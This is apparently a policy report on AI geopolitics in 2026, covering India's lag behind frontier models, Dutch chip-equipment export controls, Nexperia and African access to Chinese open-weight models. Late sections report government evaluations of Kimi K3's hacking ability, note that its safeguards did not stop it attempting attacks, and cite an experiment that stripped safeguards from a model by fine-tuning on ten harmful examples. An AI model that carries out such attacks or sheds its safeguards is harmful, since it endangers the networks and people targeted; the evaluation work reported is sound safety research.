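Suppose a frontier model costs $500 million and India can spend $20 million, a twenty-fifth as much, on a training run. India could match the model after about 37 months. If next year's frontier model costs 2.4 times as much, matching it on the same budget would take about 47 months. If frontier costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, the delay would lengthen by 8 to 14.5 months with each year's model. India's models would keep improving but fall further behind the frontier.

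An Indian company can download a Chinese model that is only about half a year behind the frontier, so copying the frontier is a poor reason for India to train its own models. Better reasons are to serve neglected languages, develop people who understand how models work, and have something to build on if Chinese developers stop releasing theirs.

How much the delay matters depends on the task. A clinic that needs accurate translation can keep the same standard for years and benefit from falling prices. A cyber-defence agency faces attackers whose tools improve, so last year's standard may not protect it. Stanford FSI reports that many national plans do not yet separate uses that need frontier models from those for which "good enough" AI will do. Making that distinction would be more useful than setting a target for the number of chips.

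These trends may not continue. Segal warns that if advanced models can speed up AI research, followers may never catch up. Leaders might also keep their methods secret, so the cost of matching an old model would fall more slowly for everyone else. But shortages of electricity and capital may slow the growth of frontier spending.

### Inside Pax Silica, outside WAICO

India joined the American-led Pax Silica in February 2026 and is not known to have joined China's WAICO. India is on the American side by membership, but the Pax Silica Declaration contains few binding duties. India has not promised to give up Chinese models or made a bargain like the UAE's.

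The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) notes that many of India's partners in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have joined WAICO, and warns that India could lose influence over AI rules by staying out. Security concerns are a likely reason for India's absence. Pakistan, its main regional rival, is one of WAICO's founders, and India also has tensions with China, including a deadly border clash in 2020.

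India would probably gain little practical help from WAICO. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but these would matter far more to Togo than to India. India can also use Chinese open-weight models without joining WAICO.

### What size can and cannot buy

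India's clearest advantage is that it can spread fixed costs over 1.4 billion people. A national-language model that costs $5 million comes to less than half a cent per Indian, but $2.50 per person in a country of two million. Unlike most smaller countries, India also has a home market large enough to support several companies that host and adapt models, so the state need not run everything itself.

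India's size also gives it some bargaining power. Stanford FSI lists market power and valuable local data among the things a country can offer in return for assured access to frontier AI, citing India's data as an example. It cautions that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before suppliers find alternatives. India also cannot take its data back once a foreign developer has trained on it.

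India's market gives it less power over chipmakers. Nvidia's revenue reached $96 billion in one quarter of 2026, and the company says supply limits its sales. Yotta's $2 billion order is about 2 per cent of that quarter's revenue, and Nvidia could probably sell the same chips elsewhere. An Indian threat to buy Chinese chips instead would not be very credible either, given India's border dispute with China and Huawei's low output.

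Despite India's size, Washington has not exempted it from US restrictions on AI. The Diffusion Rule put India in the middle tier, and the June 2026 order shut out Indian institutions that Anthropic had admitted to Project Glasswing days earlier. In Winter-Levy and colleagues' Chokepoint World, India would need leverage in the supply chain as well as a large market. Its engineers may be its best source of that leverage, but many of them work for American companies. Nvidia alone had more than 4,000 employees in India in 2024.

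India can therefore stay fairly independent in data, applications and the choice of models, but not in chips. This is an improvement on the Cray years, when an American gatekeeper decided who could use the computer. Sarvam's data centre has no such gatekeeper, though Washington could still stop the next delivery of chips.

Smaller states can build some AI capacity by running open-weight models on a modest cluster. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries with strong technical skills and diversified economies, because it requires making competing systems work together and avoiding lock-in to one supplier. Its examples are Japan and Singapore. Singapore has only about six million people, so skill and money can partly make up for size.

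## The Netherlands: bargaining power from a supply-chain monopoly

India and the UAE depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips. Those suppliers depend on the Netherlands, where one company, ASML, makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Nobody has mass-produced chips as advanced as Nvidia's without these machines. The Dutch case is a good test of whether a monopoly in the supply chain gives a small ally any power over its patron.

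### Why EUV has no substitute

A lithography machine uses light to project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process but can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best machines of the previous generation use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives a minimum half-pitch of about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 0.33, can reach about 10 nanometres.

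This light is very hard to produce and handle. The machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into a glowing plasma. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to make the process reliable enough for a factory. ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV.

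Chinese chipmakers can partly get around the problem by exposing the same wafer several times with a DUV machine, shifting the pattern slightly each time. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has made fairly advanced chips for Huawei this way. But each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of defects, so DUV machines are a poor substitute for EUV. They are still good enough that the US government wants to keep them out of China too.

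### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

ASML assembles its machines in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, but the EUV light source comes from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego. American export law can cover foreign goods on two grounds. The first is their American content, which must exceed 25 per cent of the value for most goods going to China. The second is the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

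At first ASML's machines fell outside these rules. Reuters reported in 2020 that American officials had audited an EUV machine and found less than 25 per cent American content, so they had to persuade the Dutch government to stop a sale to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security lowered the threshold to zero for certain DUV machines going to advanced Chinese factories. It exempted machines covered by the exporting country's own export controls, which has shaped Dutch policy since.

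### From one withheld licence to a national list

In 2018, the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the government let the licence expire. *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a 2024 Reuters story carried by XM, notes that the Dutch have never let an EUV machine go to China.

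Restrictions on DUV machines came later. The United States tightened its own controls in October 2022 and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000i and newer DUV models. Liesje Schreinemacher, the minister responsible, cited national security in the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

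Washington wanted tighter controls, and its October 2023 rule covered two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, that the Dutch had not restricted. Around the end of that year, the Dutch government also partly revoked a licence for two newer models. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) describes the effect as limited to a small number of Chinese customers.

In September 2024 the Dutch added the 1970i and 1980i to their own export control list. Because of the exception in the American rule, ASML now had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export them. The change probably made little difference to Chinese buyers, but the Dutch regained the power to decide by adopting roughly the same restriction the Americans had imposed. In April 2025 the Dutch government extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment.

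### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to make allies follow American controls on chipmaking equipment. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing such equipment in China, after which the Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A House committee version would extend the deadline to 240 days and expire after five years (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026).

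That version would close most legal ways around the controls. It covers any foreign machine that contains controlled American content, or a chip presumed to have been made with American technology or equipment. Since a lithography machine is full of chips, ASML could hardly avoid American jurisdiction by replacing its American parts. The Commerce Department would also send "is-informed" letters, like the one it used against Anthropic in June, directly to the chief executives of allied toolmakers. It could lift its controls for an ally that adopted equivalent ones, but would have to reimpose them if it decided the ally had weakened its own.

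The bill's largest practical effect would be on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron station engineers permanently in Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this at factories making advanced chips, and complain that their rivals can. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without outside help. ChinaTalk is more sceptical, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same work for another employer, and Chinese firms could supply some of the parts. But China has nothing close to ASML's lithography machines, so it would struggle to replace them once they broke down.

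The Dutch object above all to Washington making the decision for them. In Beijing in November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen rejected "unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect" (quoted in The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026). Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML could lose all its business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

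The government has lobbied hard. Ministers travelled to Washington in June, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten has sought European support. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has also argued that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

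None of this had stopped the bill by 9 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House had included it in the final version of its annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. A day or so earlier, a senator had suggested that the measure might slip to 2027. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week for more talks.

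### What the Netherlands got in return

The Netherlands has gained some freedom from American controls. The Diffusion Rule put it in its top tier, and when Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Dutch and Japanese exports. The House version of the MATCH Act lists removing such exemptions as one way to pressure an ally that does not comply.

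The June 2026 order gave Dutch users no special treatment, and they waited as long to get Fable 5 back as users in countries with no place in the chip supply chain. There is no public sign that the Dutch government had asked for guaranteed access to American models in return for its export controls, although some proposals for middle powers now recommend such a deal.

ASML has grown despite the controls. It earned nearly a third of its revenue in China in 2025 and expects about 20 per cent in 2026, but demand for AI chips elsewhere has more than made up the difference. Quell reports record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk, which would be most of ASML's Chinese business. The company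 could survive that loss, but the Netherlands would bear a large cost for an American policy.

### Nexperia: China closes a chokepoint

In autumn 2025 the Netherlands faced a supply-chain chokepoint that it did not control. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors. These have little to do with AI and often cost only a few cents, but a car contains hundreds of them.

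The United States had blacklisted Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the blacklist's restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He cited serious governance failings and a risk that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption from the new rule. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

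China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The ban hurt because the company made its silicon wafers mainly in Europe but sent most of them to Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging. About 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from the Dongguan plant, according to the head of the Chinese unit, cited in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

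Carmakers had other possible suppliers, but they have to test and approve a new component before using it, which takes months. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages, and Bosch, which supplies many carmakers, put some staff on shorter hours.

The meeting between Trump and Xi on 30 October, which the Netherlands did not attend, did the most to end the immediate crisis. China then began to allow exports for civilian use, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

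After Nexperia's European side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, the Chinese side found other sources. Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026)). Wingtech rejects the claim and is itself demanding 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, and court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might buy a stake in Nexperia (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

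### When a chokepoint gives leverage

Winter-Levy and colleagues claim that supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every future. A country needs four things to use that leverage, and considering each separately makes the claim easier to judge.

A supplier has bargaining power only if the buyer has no substitute, at least for long enough to matter. The House version of the MATCH Act would have officials consider whether any country of concern makes comparable equipment in high volume. EUV equipment clearly counts as a chokepoint by that standard. Nexperia's components do not, but they were a chokepoint for a while because replacements took months to approve.

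As a small trading country, the Netherlands is badly placed to withstand retaliation. China caused trouble across the car industry with only a ban on cheap components, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports Chinese anger at the MATCH Act as well. The United States could hurt the Netherlands more than China could, through trade, defence or the supply of parts from San Diego.

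The Dutch government can block some of ASML's exports, but it does not own the company or decide where it invests. Washington can also restrict what ASML sells, so the Dutch government only partly controls this supply-chain chokepoint.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales to China will make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. He has an interest in saying so, and China would be trying anyway after losing access to EUV machines in 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the light but had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the Netherlands still has several years of leverage, and probably more, because China would need longer to make such machines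 in quantity.

Even a country that meets all four conditions may have leverage that works too slowly. In Chokepoint World, Washington could cut off a hosted model in an evening, as it did in June 2026. If the Dutch responded by refusing to ship new EUV machines, the installed ones would keep making chips, and American developers might not notice a shortage for a year or more. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts would work faster, but most EUV machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so it would first hurt two countries that had no part in the dispute.

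Winter-Levy and colleagues think leverage is most valuable where AI poses the greatest risks to middle powers' economies and political standing. That is plausible for deterrence, since the more the United States depends on new chips, the more a lasting conflict with the Netherlands would harm it. If progress is slow and good models are cheap, chipmakers would still buy ASML's machines, but threatening to withhold them would achieve less. A chokepoint is therefore valuable in many futures, but often more for income than for bargaining.

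### South Korean memory, Taiwanese chips and critical minerals

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The main alternative, the American company Micron, could not quickly replace them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) includes South Korea among the "technological swing states", which have enough technology and flexibility to gain from delaying a choice between the great powers. Washington already limited that choice for memory in December 2024, when it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea. Retaliation by China is also a serious danger, because both companies have large factories there.

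Taiwan has a stronger position in manufacturing. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and no competitor could replace it soon. But Taiwan needs American weapons and political support to deter a Chinese attack, so it can hardly threaten to withhold chips from the United States. Export restrictions have proved difficult even against a less powerful country. In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its representative office there, but suspended them within days. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona at American urging, which will slowly reduce Taiwan's leverage.

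Critical minerals are usually easier to replace than EUV machines, because deposits exist in many countries. Refining capacity is harder to replace, and China dominates it. When China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on China over the following decade, though China still supplies most of its rare earths. A country that only mines, as Kazakhstan largely does, has less power than one that refines, but it may be able to bargain for factories. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 and attracted many smelters, funded mostly with Chinese money.

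### Can a patron take over the chokepoint?

ASML's monopoly might even have reduced Dutch independence. A supply-chain monopoly is useful to a country only if that country decides when to restrict supply, and nearly every Dutch restriction on chipmaking machines followed an American request or rule. All of the restrictions served to weaken China, America's rival. Without ASML, the Netherlands would have less to offer the United States but would also face no demand to give up sales in China.

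Europe has resisted this kind of pressure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk, which recounts the episode, argues that the MATCH Act would cause less outrage because the United States has negotiated over chipmaking equipment for years, the Dutch and Japanese already accept some use of American law against smuggling, and the bill threatens company profits rather than Europe's energy supply.

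Mutual dependence gives the Netherlands protection against the most extreme measures. If Washington cut ASML off from American technology, it would endanger the supply of machines to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and therefore of the chips that American AI developers need. For the same reason, the United States is unlikely to try to exclude the Netherlands from AI altogether for long. But a ban on servicing machines in China would do American developers little harm, so the Dutch can't rely on mutual dependence to prevent it.

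If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the Dutch government could refuse to comply and see whether Washington would punish ASML. Or it could write the American restrictions into Dutch law, as it did in 2024, and issue the licences itself. That would preserve some discretion over individual cases, though the House version of the act would let Washington take back those decisions if the Dutch became too lenient.

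## African countries: little computing power and Chinese open models

Most African countries have very few AI chips, and the best open-weight models available to them are now Chinese. They also lack a monopoly like that of the Netherlands, which can withhold a machine that nobody else makes.

### Compute deserts

In 2024 the Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins sorted countries by the AI chips that cloud companies rent out there. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training advanced models, "Compute South" countries host chips suited mainly to inference, and "Compute Desert" countries have no AI chips for rent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that they found a public cloud region (a group of data centres whose computers anyone can rent) in only 39 countries, of which only 30 offered AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 regions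 with such chips, while the other 28 countries had 52 between them.

At that time the large American cloud companies had African regions only in South Africa, so nearly all of the continent's 54 countries counted as deserts. The label slightly overstates the shortage, because the count left out chips that universities and companies own. The supply is also growing. In 2025 the African technology company Cassava announced plans for about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and 12,000 more over several years, including some for Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Even if all 15,000 arrive, they will number less than half of the chips in India's subsidised pool, though Africa has slightly more people.

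American export controls explain little of the shortage of computing power. Egypt, Libya and the Democratic Republic of Congo are on the 2023 licensing list, but Kenya and Nigeria are not, so buyers there generally need no licence. Money and electricity are larger obstacles. *Africa in the World*, from the African Futures programme at the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, puts economic output per person in sub-Saharan Africa at 9 per cent of the EU average, after adjusting for prices. An Nvidia chip costs at least as much in Lagos as in Frankfurt. About 600 million Africans have no electricity.

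The falling cost of using AI may narrow the gap for users, but those who rent AI from a foreign company still depend on that company.

### Who supplies Kenya and its neighbours

The Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE are major suppliers of telecoms equipment across Africa. In Kenya, the largest mobile operator, Safaricom, uses equipment from Huawei and from Nokia of Finland. Safaricom's mobile-money service, M-Pesa, moved to a Huawei platform in 2015. Huawei also built a Chinese-financed national data centre at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi.

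American companies are stronger in cloud services and models. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, the Emirati company that had just given up its Chinese holdings, announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya, including a geothermal-powered data centre. Like the sums announced in Kazakhstan, this figure does not show how many AI chips will arrive. According to DataReportal's figures for 2025, 42 per cent of Kenyan internet users had used ChatGPT in the previous month, the highest share of any country surveyed.

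African developers have used open-weight models mainly to serve languages that large companies neglect. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, adapted Meta's Llama to answer questions in Swahili from pregnant women and new mothers. In 2025 the Nigerian government released N-ATLaS, a small Llama model adapted for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Sunbird AI in Uganda built its models of Ugandan languages on Alibaba's Qwen.

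Sunbird's choice may become the usual one. American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but Woodward and Rogoyski observe that Chinese companies now lead in releasing them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says Chinese open-weight models are spreading around the world because developers can deploy and customise them freely.

### What a more hostile world could cost Africa

The Institute for Security Studies has modelled how four international orders would affect Africa by 2050. It uses International Futures, a University of Denver model that forecasts long-term development country by country. The scenarios differ in how open the world is to trade and cooperation, and in how much governments do about inequality and the environment.

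In the Sustainable World, African states move from a free-trade area to a common market, birth rates fall faster, and schools, health and government improve. In the Growth World, trade is open and the United States and China reach a pragmatic arrangement, but governments redistribute less. The Divided World has protectionism and competing blocs. In the World at War, US-China competition dominates everything and a series of wars spreads, probably starting in the Middle East.

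| Scenario | African economy in 2050 (2021 dollars) | Implied growth per year | Military spending in 2050, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable World | Over $17 trillion | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Growth World | About $13.4 trillion | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| Divided World | $10.8 trillion | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| World at War | $9.6 trillion | 4.2% | 5.5% |

The scenarios start from 2025, when Africa's economy was worth $3.4 trillion and 1.6 per cent of it went to the military. In the World at War scenario, African governments would spend about $530 billion on their armed forces in 2050, compared with about $200 billion in the Sustainable World, even though Africa's economy would be little more than half as large as in the Sustainable World.

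ISS African Futures' *Africa cannot afford a security-first world* projects that African output per person in 2050, adjusted for prices, would be $8,000 in its World at War scenario and $12,640 in its Sustainable World scenario. About 463 million Africans would live in extreme poverty in the World at War, compared with 207 million in the Sustainable World. Even the World at War, the worst scenario, would be an improvement on 2025, when output per person was $6,135 and 601 million people were extremely poor.

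These figures do not measure the economic damage AI rivalry would do, because none of the scenarios is defined by access to chips or models. The institute also concedes that the World at War does not adequately account for AI outside human control. The Sustainable World includes reforms that African governments could make or neglect whatever the great powers do. Comparing the Growth World with the Divided World, which the institute considers closest to the present, gives a fairer measure of the losses from a fractured world. Africa's economy in 2050 would be about a fifth smaller in the Divided World than in the Growth World. Most of that loss would probably come from trade and finance, with restrictions on AI adding to it.

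### Could rivalry make the world safer?

ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* makes a more hopeful argument, which does not come from the model. It puts the American lead over China at seven months, or 2.7 per cent in performance, and treats this as near-parity. It then compares AI to nuclear weapons. The United States, the only country to have used them, did so when it had no nuclear rival. Once the Soviet Union caught up, fear of mutual destruction prevented their use and eventually led to treaties and inspections. On this view, two evenly matched AI powers are more likely to agree on rules than a single dominant one.

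The history fits the argument only loosely, since the United States still had roughly three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Each side's ability to do the other terrible harm mattered more than parity. A narrow gap in AI may also encourage both sides to race, since either could expect to take the lead. The argument therefore gives a reason why Washington and Beijing might cooperate, but little evidence that they will.

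Such an agreement could also harm third countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred every other member from having them. A similar agreement on AI might end the release of powerful open-weight models, and the institute's article recommends ending it. The article warns that a terrorist group could modify an open model, whereas the developer of a closed model can switch it off.

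Gomes argues, on the contrary, that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips, unsupervised services and whichever foreign provider still accepts them. African governments face a further problem, because whoever could switch off a closed model would almost certainly be in the United States or China. The security case for restricting open weights is strong for models that can find and exploit serious software flaws, but much weaker for a small model that answers questions about pregnancy in Swahili.

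### How good is Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight fallback in the summer of 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July, about two weeks after foreign users regained access to Fable 5, and published the weights later that month.

K3 came close to the best American models on general work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that K3 scored 93.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 92.6 for Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one programming test it scored 67.5, compared with 70 for Fable 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's figures, and some comparisons favour K3 because Fable 5's safeguards passed part of the work to a weaker model. Moonshot AI concedes that K3 trails both models overall.

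The gap was much wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives detailed scores from the July test by the British and American government institutes. On the browser flaws, a model's score reflects how far it got, from triggering the flaw to taking control of the target. K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

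In the attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average without help, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The network had no active defenders, and the American models ran without their usual safeguards. The institutes call the results preliminary.

This is hard to convert into a lag in months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking in June. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. But the institute warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both exercises but never gained full control of a target, so it had apparently not made that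 jump by July.

An African health ministry that needs translations and summaries would thus lose little by using K3. A national cyber agency would lose much more, and it has to expect attackers to use K3 too. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and the institutes judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given initial access.

### Why a free model needs expensive hardware

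Anyone can download K3 at no charge, but running it takes a lot of memory. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them as 4-bit numbers:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so five could hold the weights. A server needs more memory than that because it also has to keep track of each user's conversation. Dell lists a server with eight B300s as compatible with K3, and such machines cost several hundred thousand dollars. According to Hyperstack, a cloud company, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections.

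K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", groups of parameters that specialise during training. It uses 16 of them for each token, so only about 104 billion parameters are active at once. This design reduces the computation needed, but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts.

A user who can accept slow output could run the model without AI chips. An ordinary server with two terabytes of standard memory can hold the model, but it must read the active parameters, about 52 gigabytes, for each token. At 500 gigabytes per second, a reasonable speed for such a machine, it would produce at most ten tokens a second for a single user. Eight B300s can read their memory more than a hundred times as fast. The server would be adequate for translating documents overnight but too slow to serve a ministry.

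Running 64 chips takes roughly 130 kilowatts of electricity, or about two kilowatts per chip including cooling. Any national grid can easily supply that much, but the supply has to be constant, so in many African cities the owner would also have to pay for generators or batteries.

Most African users will either rent K3 or choose a smaller model. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* gives the price of Moonshot's hosted version as $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, about half what some American competitors charge. But renting makes users depend on a foreign server again. A model with eight billion parameters, like the one behind N-ATLaS, needs only four gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter and runs on a laptop. Nobody abroad can withdraw such a model, but it is much less capable than K3.

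### Chinese limits on access

In early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the talks covered both open and closed models. Quartz (2026) adds that officials in Beijing feared that someone would use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese systems. It also describes a proposal Chinese legal scholars made in May, under which routine open-source software would need only registration, intermediate tools would undergo a security review, and developers would keep the most powerful systems inside China or not release them at all.

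China's government formally proposed AI export controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software flaws.

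The draft covers the transfer of the technology itself, including deployment on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It could therefore restrict the option that is more useful to a government that wants independence. Kenya could go on using a service that runs in China, where the supplier can monitor its use and cut off access, but might lose the chance to run the next model in Nairobi.

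China's AI export controls have stopped very little so far. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could keep selling "as usual". The developer Z.ai also published the weights of GLM-5.3 in October.

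The list of technologies was still a draft at the end of October, though EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers had required advance registration since the day of the proposal. No final list has been publicly reported since then. As of December 2026, Chinese developers can therefore still publish their models' weights, but Beijing now has a procedure it could use to stop them.

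### American pressure against Chinese models

The US government has come close to punishing Chinese developers several times. The Commerce Department considered blacklisting several in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the blacklist, but by June the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

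The release of K3 revived the idea. Five days later the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). But that summer the White House also drew up a framework for testing new models, which stated that it did not restrict open models after their release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a description of limits on Chinese models as a separate fight, still under negotiation.

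In October the US administration barred civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products. Beijing promised to respond to any substantive harm, according to a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). A month later, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, The Record reported. As of early December, Washington was not known to have sanctioned the model makers or imposed a general ban.

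None of these measures forbids a Nigerian company from using DeepSeek, but they could make it more difficult. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the ban may influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose. If American cloud companies dropped Chinese models, their African customers would lose the easiest way to rent them. Sanctions could also lead banks to refuse payments to a Chinese developer. Free downloads would be harder to stop, because Moonshot publishes K3 on the Chinese platform ModelScope as well as on Hugging Face.

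The US State Department has also told its embassies to warn other countries about Chinese models, MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. MacCarthy doubts that Washington could organise a worldwide boycott like its campaign against Huawei, because the June order showed that American models could suddenly become unavailable. African governments have even less reason to join a boycott. Huawei remains a major supplier to them despite years of American warnings, and if the warnings about Chinese models prove right, replacing the models would cost less than replacing a telephone network.

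### Restrictions after an attack

A serious attack using an open Chinese model could change policy faster than any of these negotiations. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing might restrict future releases if somebody used Chinese models against Chinese interests. Washington would probably respond similarly to an attack on American infrastructure.

Such an attack is plausible because users can remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. Gomes cites an experiment in which this took only ten harmful examples and cost less than 20 cents. The method worked on both an open model and a closed one that customers could adjust. But the developer of a closed model can detect the misuse and cancel the account, whereas Moonshot cannot stop the misuse of a copy of K3 on somebody else's computer.

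As of December 2026, no attack is known to have led either government to restrict open weights. The limits on technology for malicious code in China's October draft suggest that Beijing is already worried about such attacks. If a ban came, users could keep the models they had, but the damage would grow as those models aged. A cyber agency would feel it sooner than a Swahili-language health service.

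### Affordable capacity or a new dependence?

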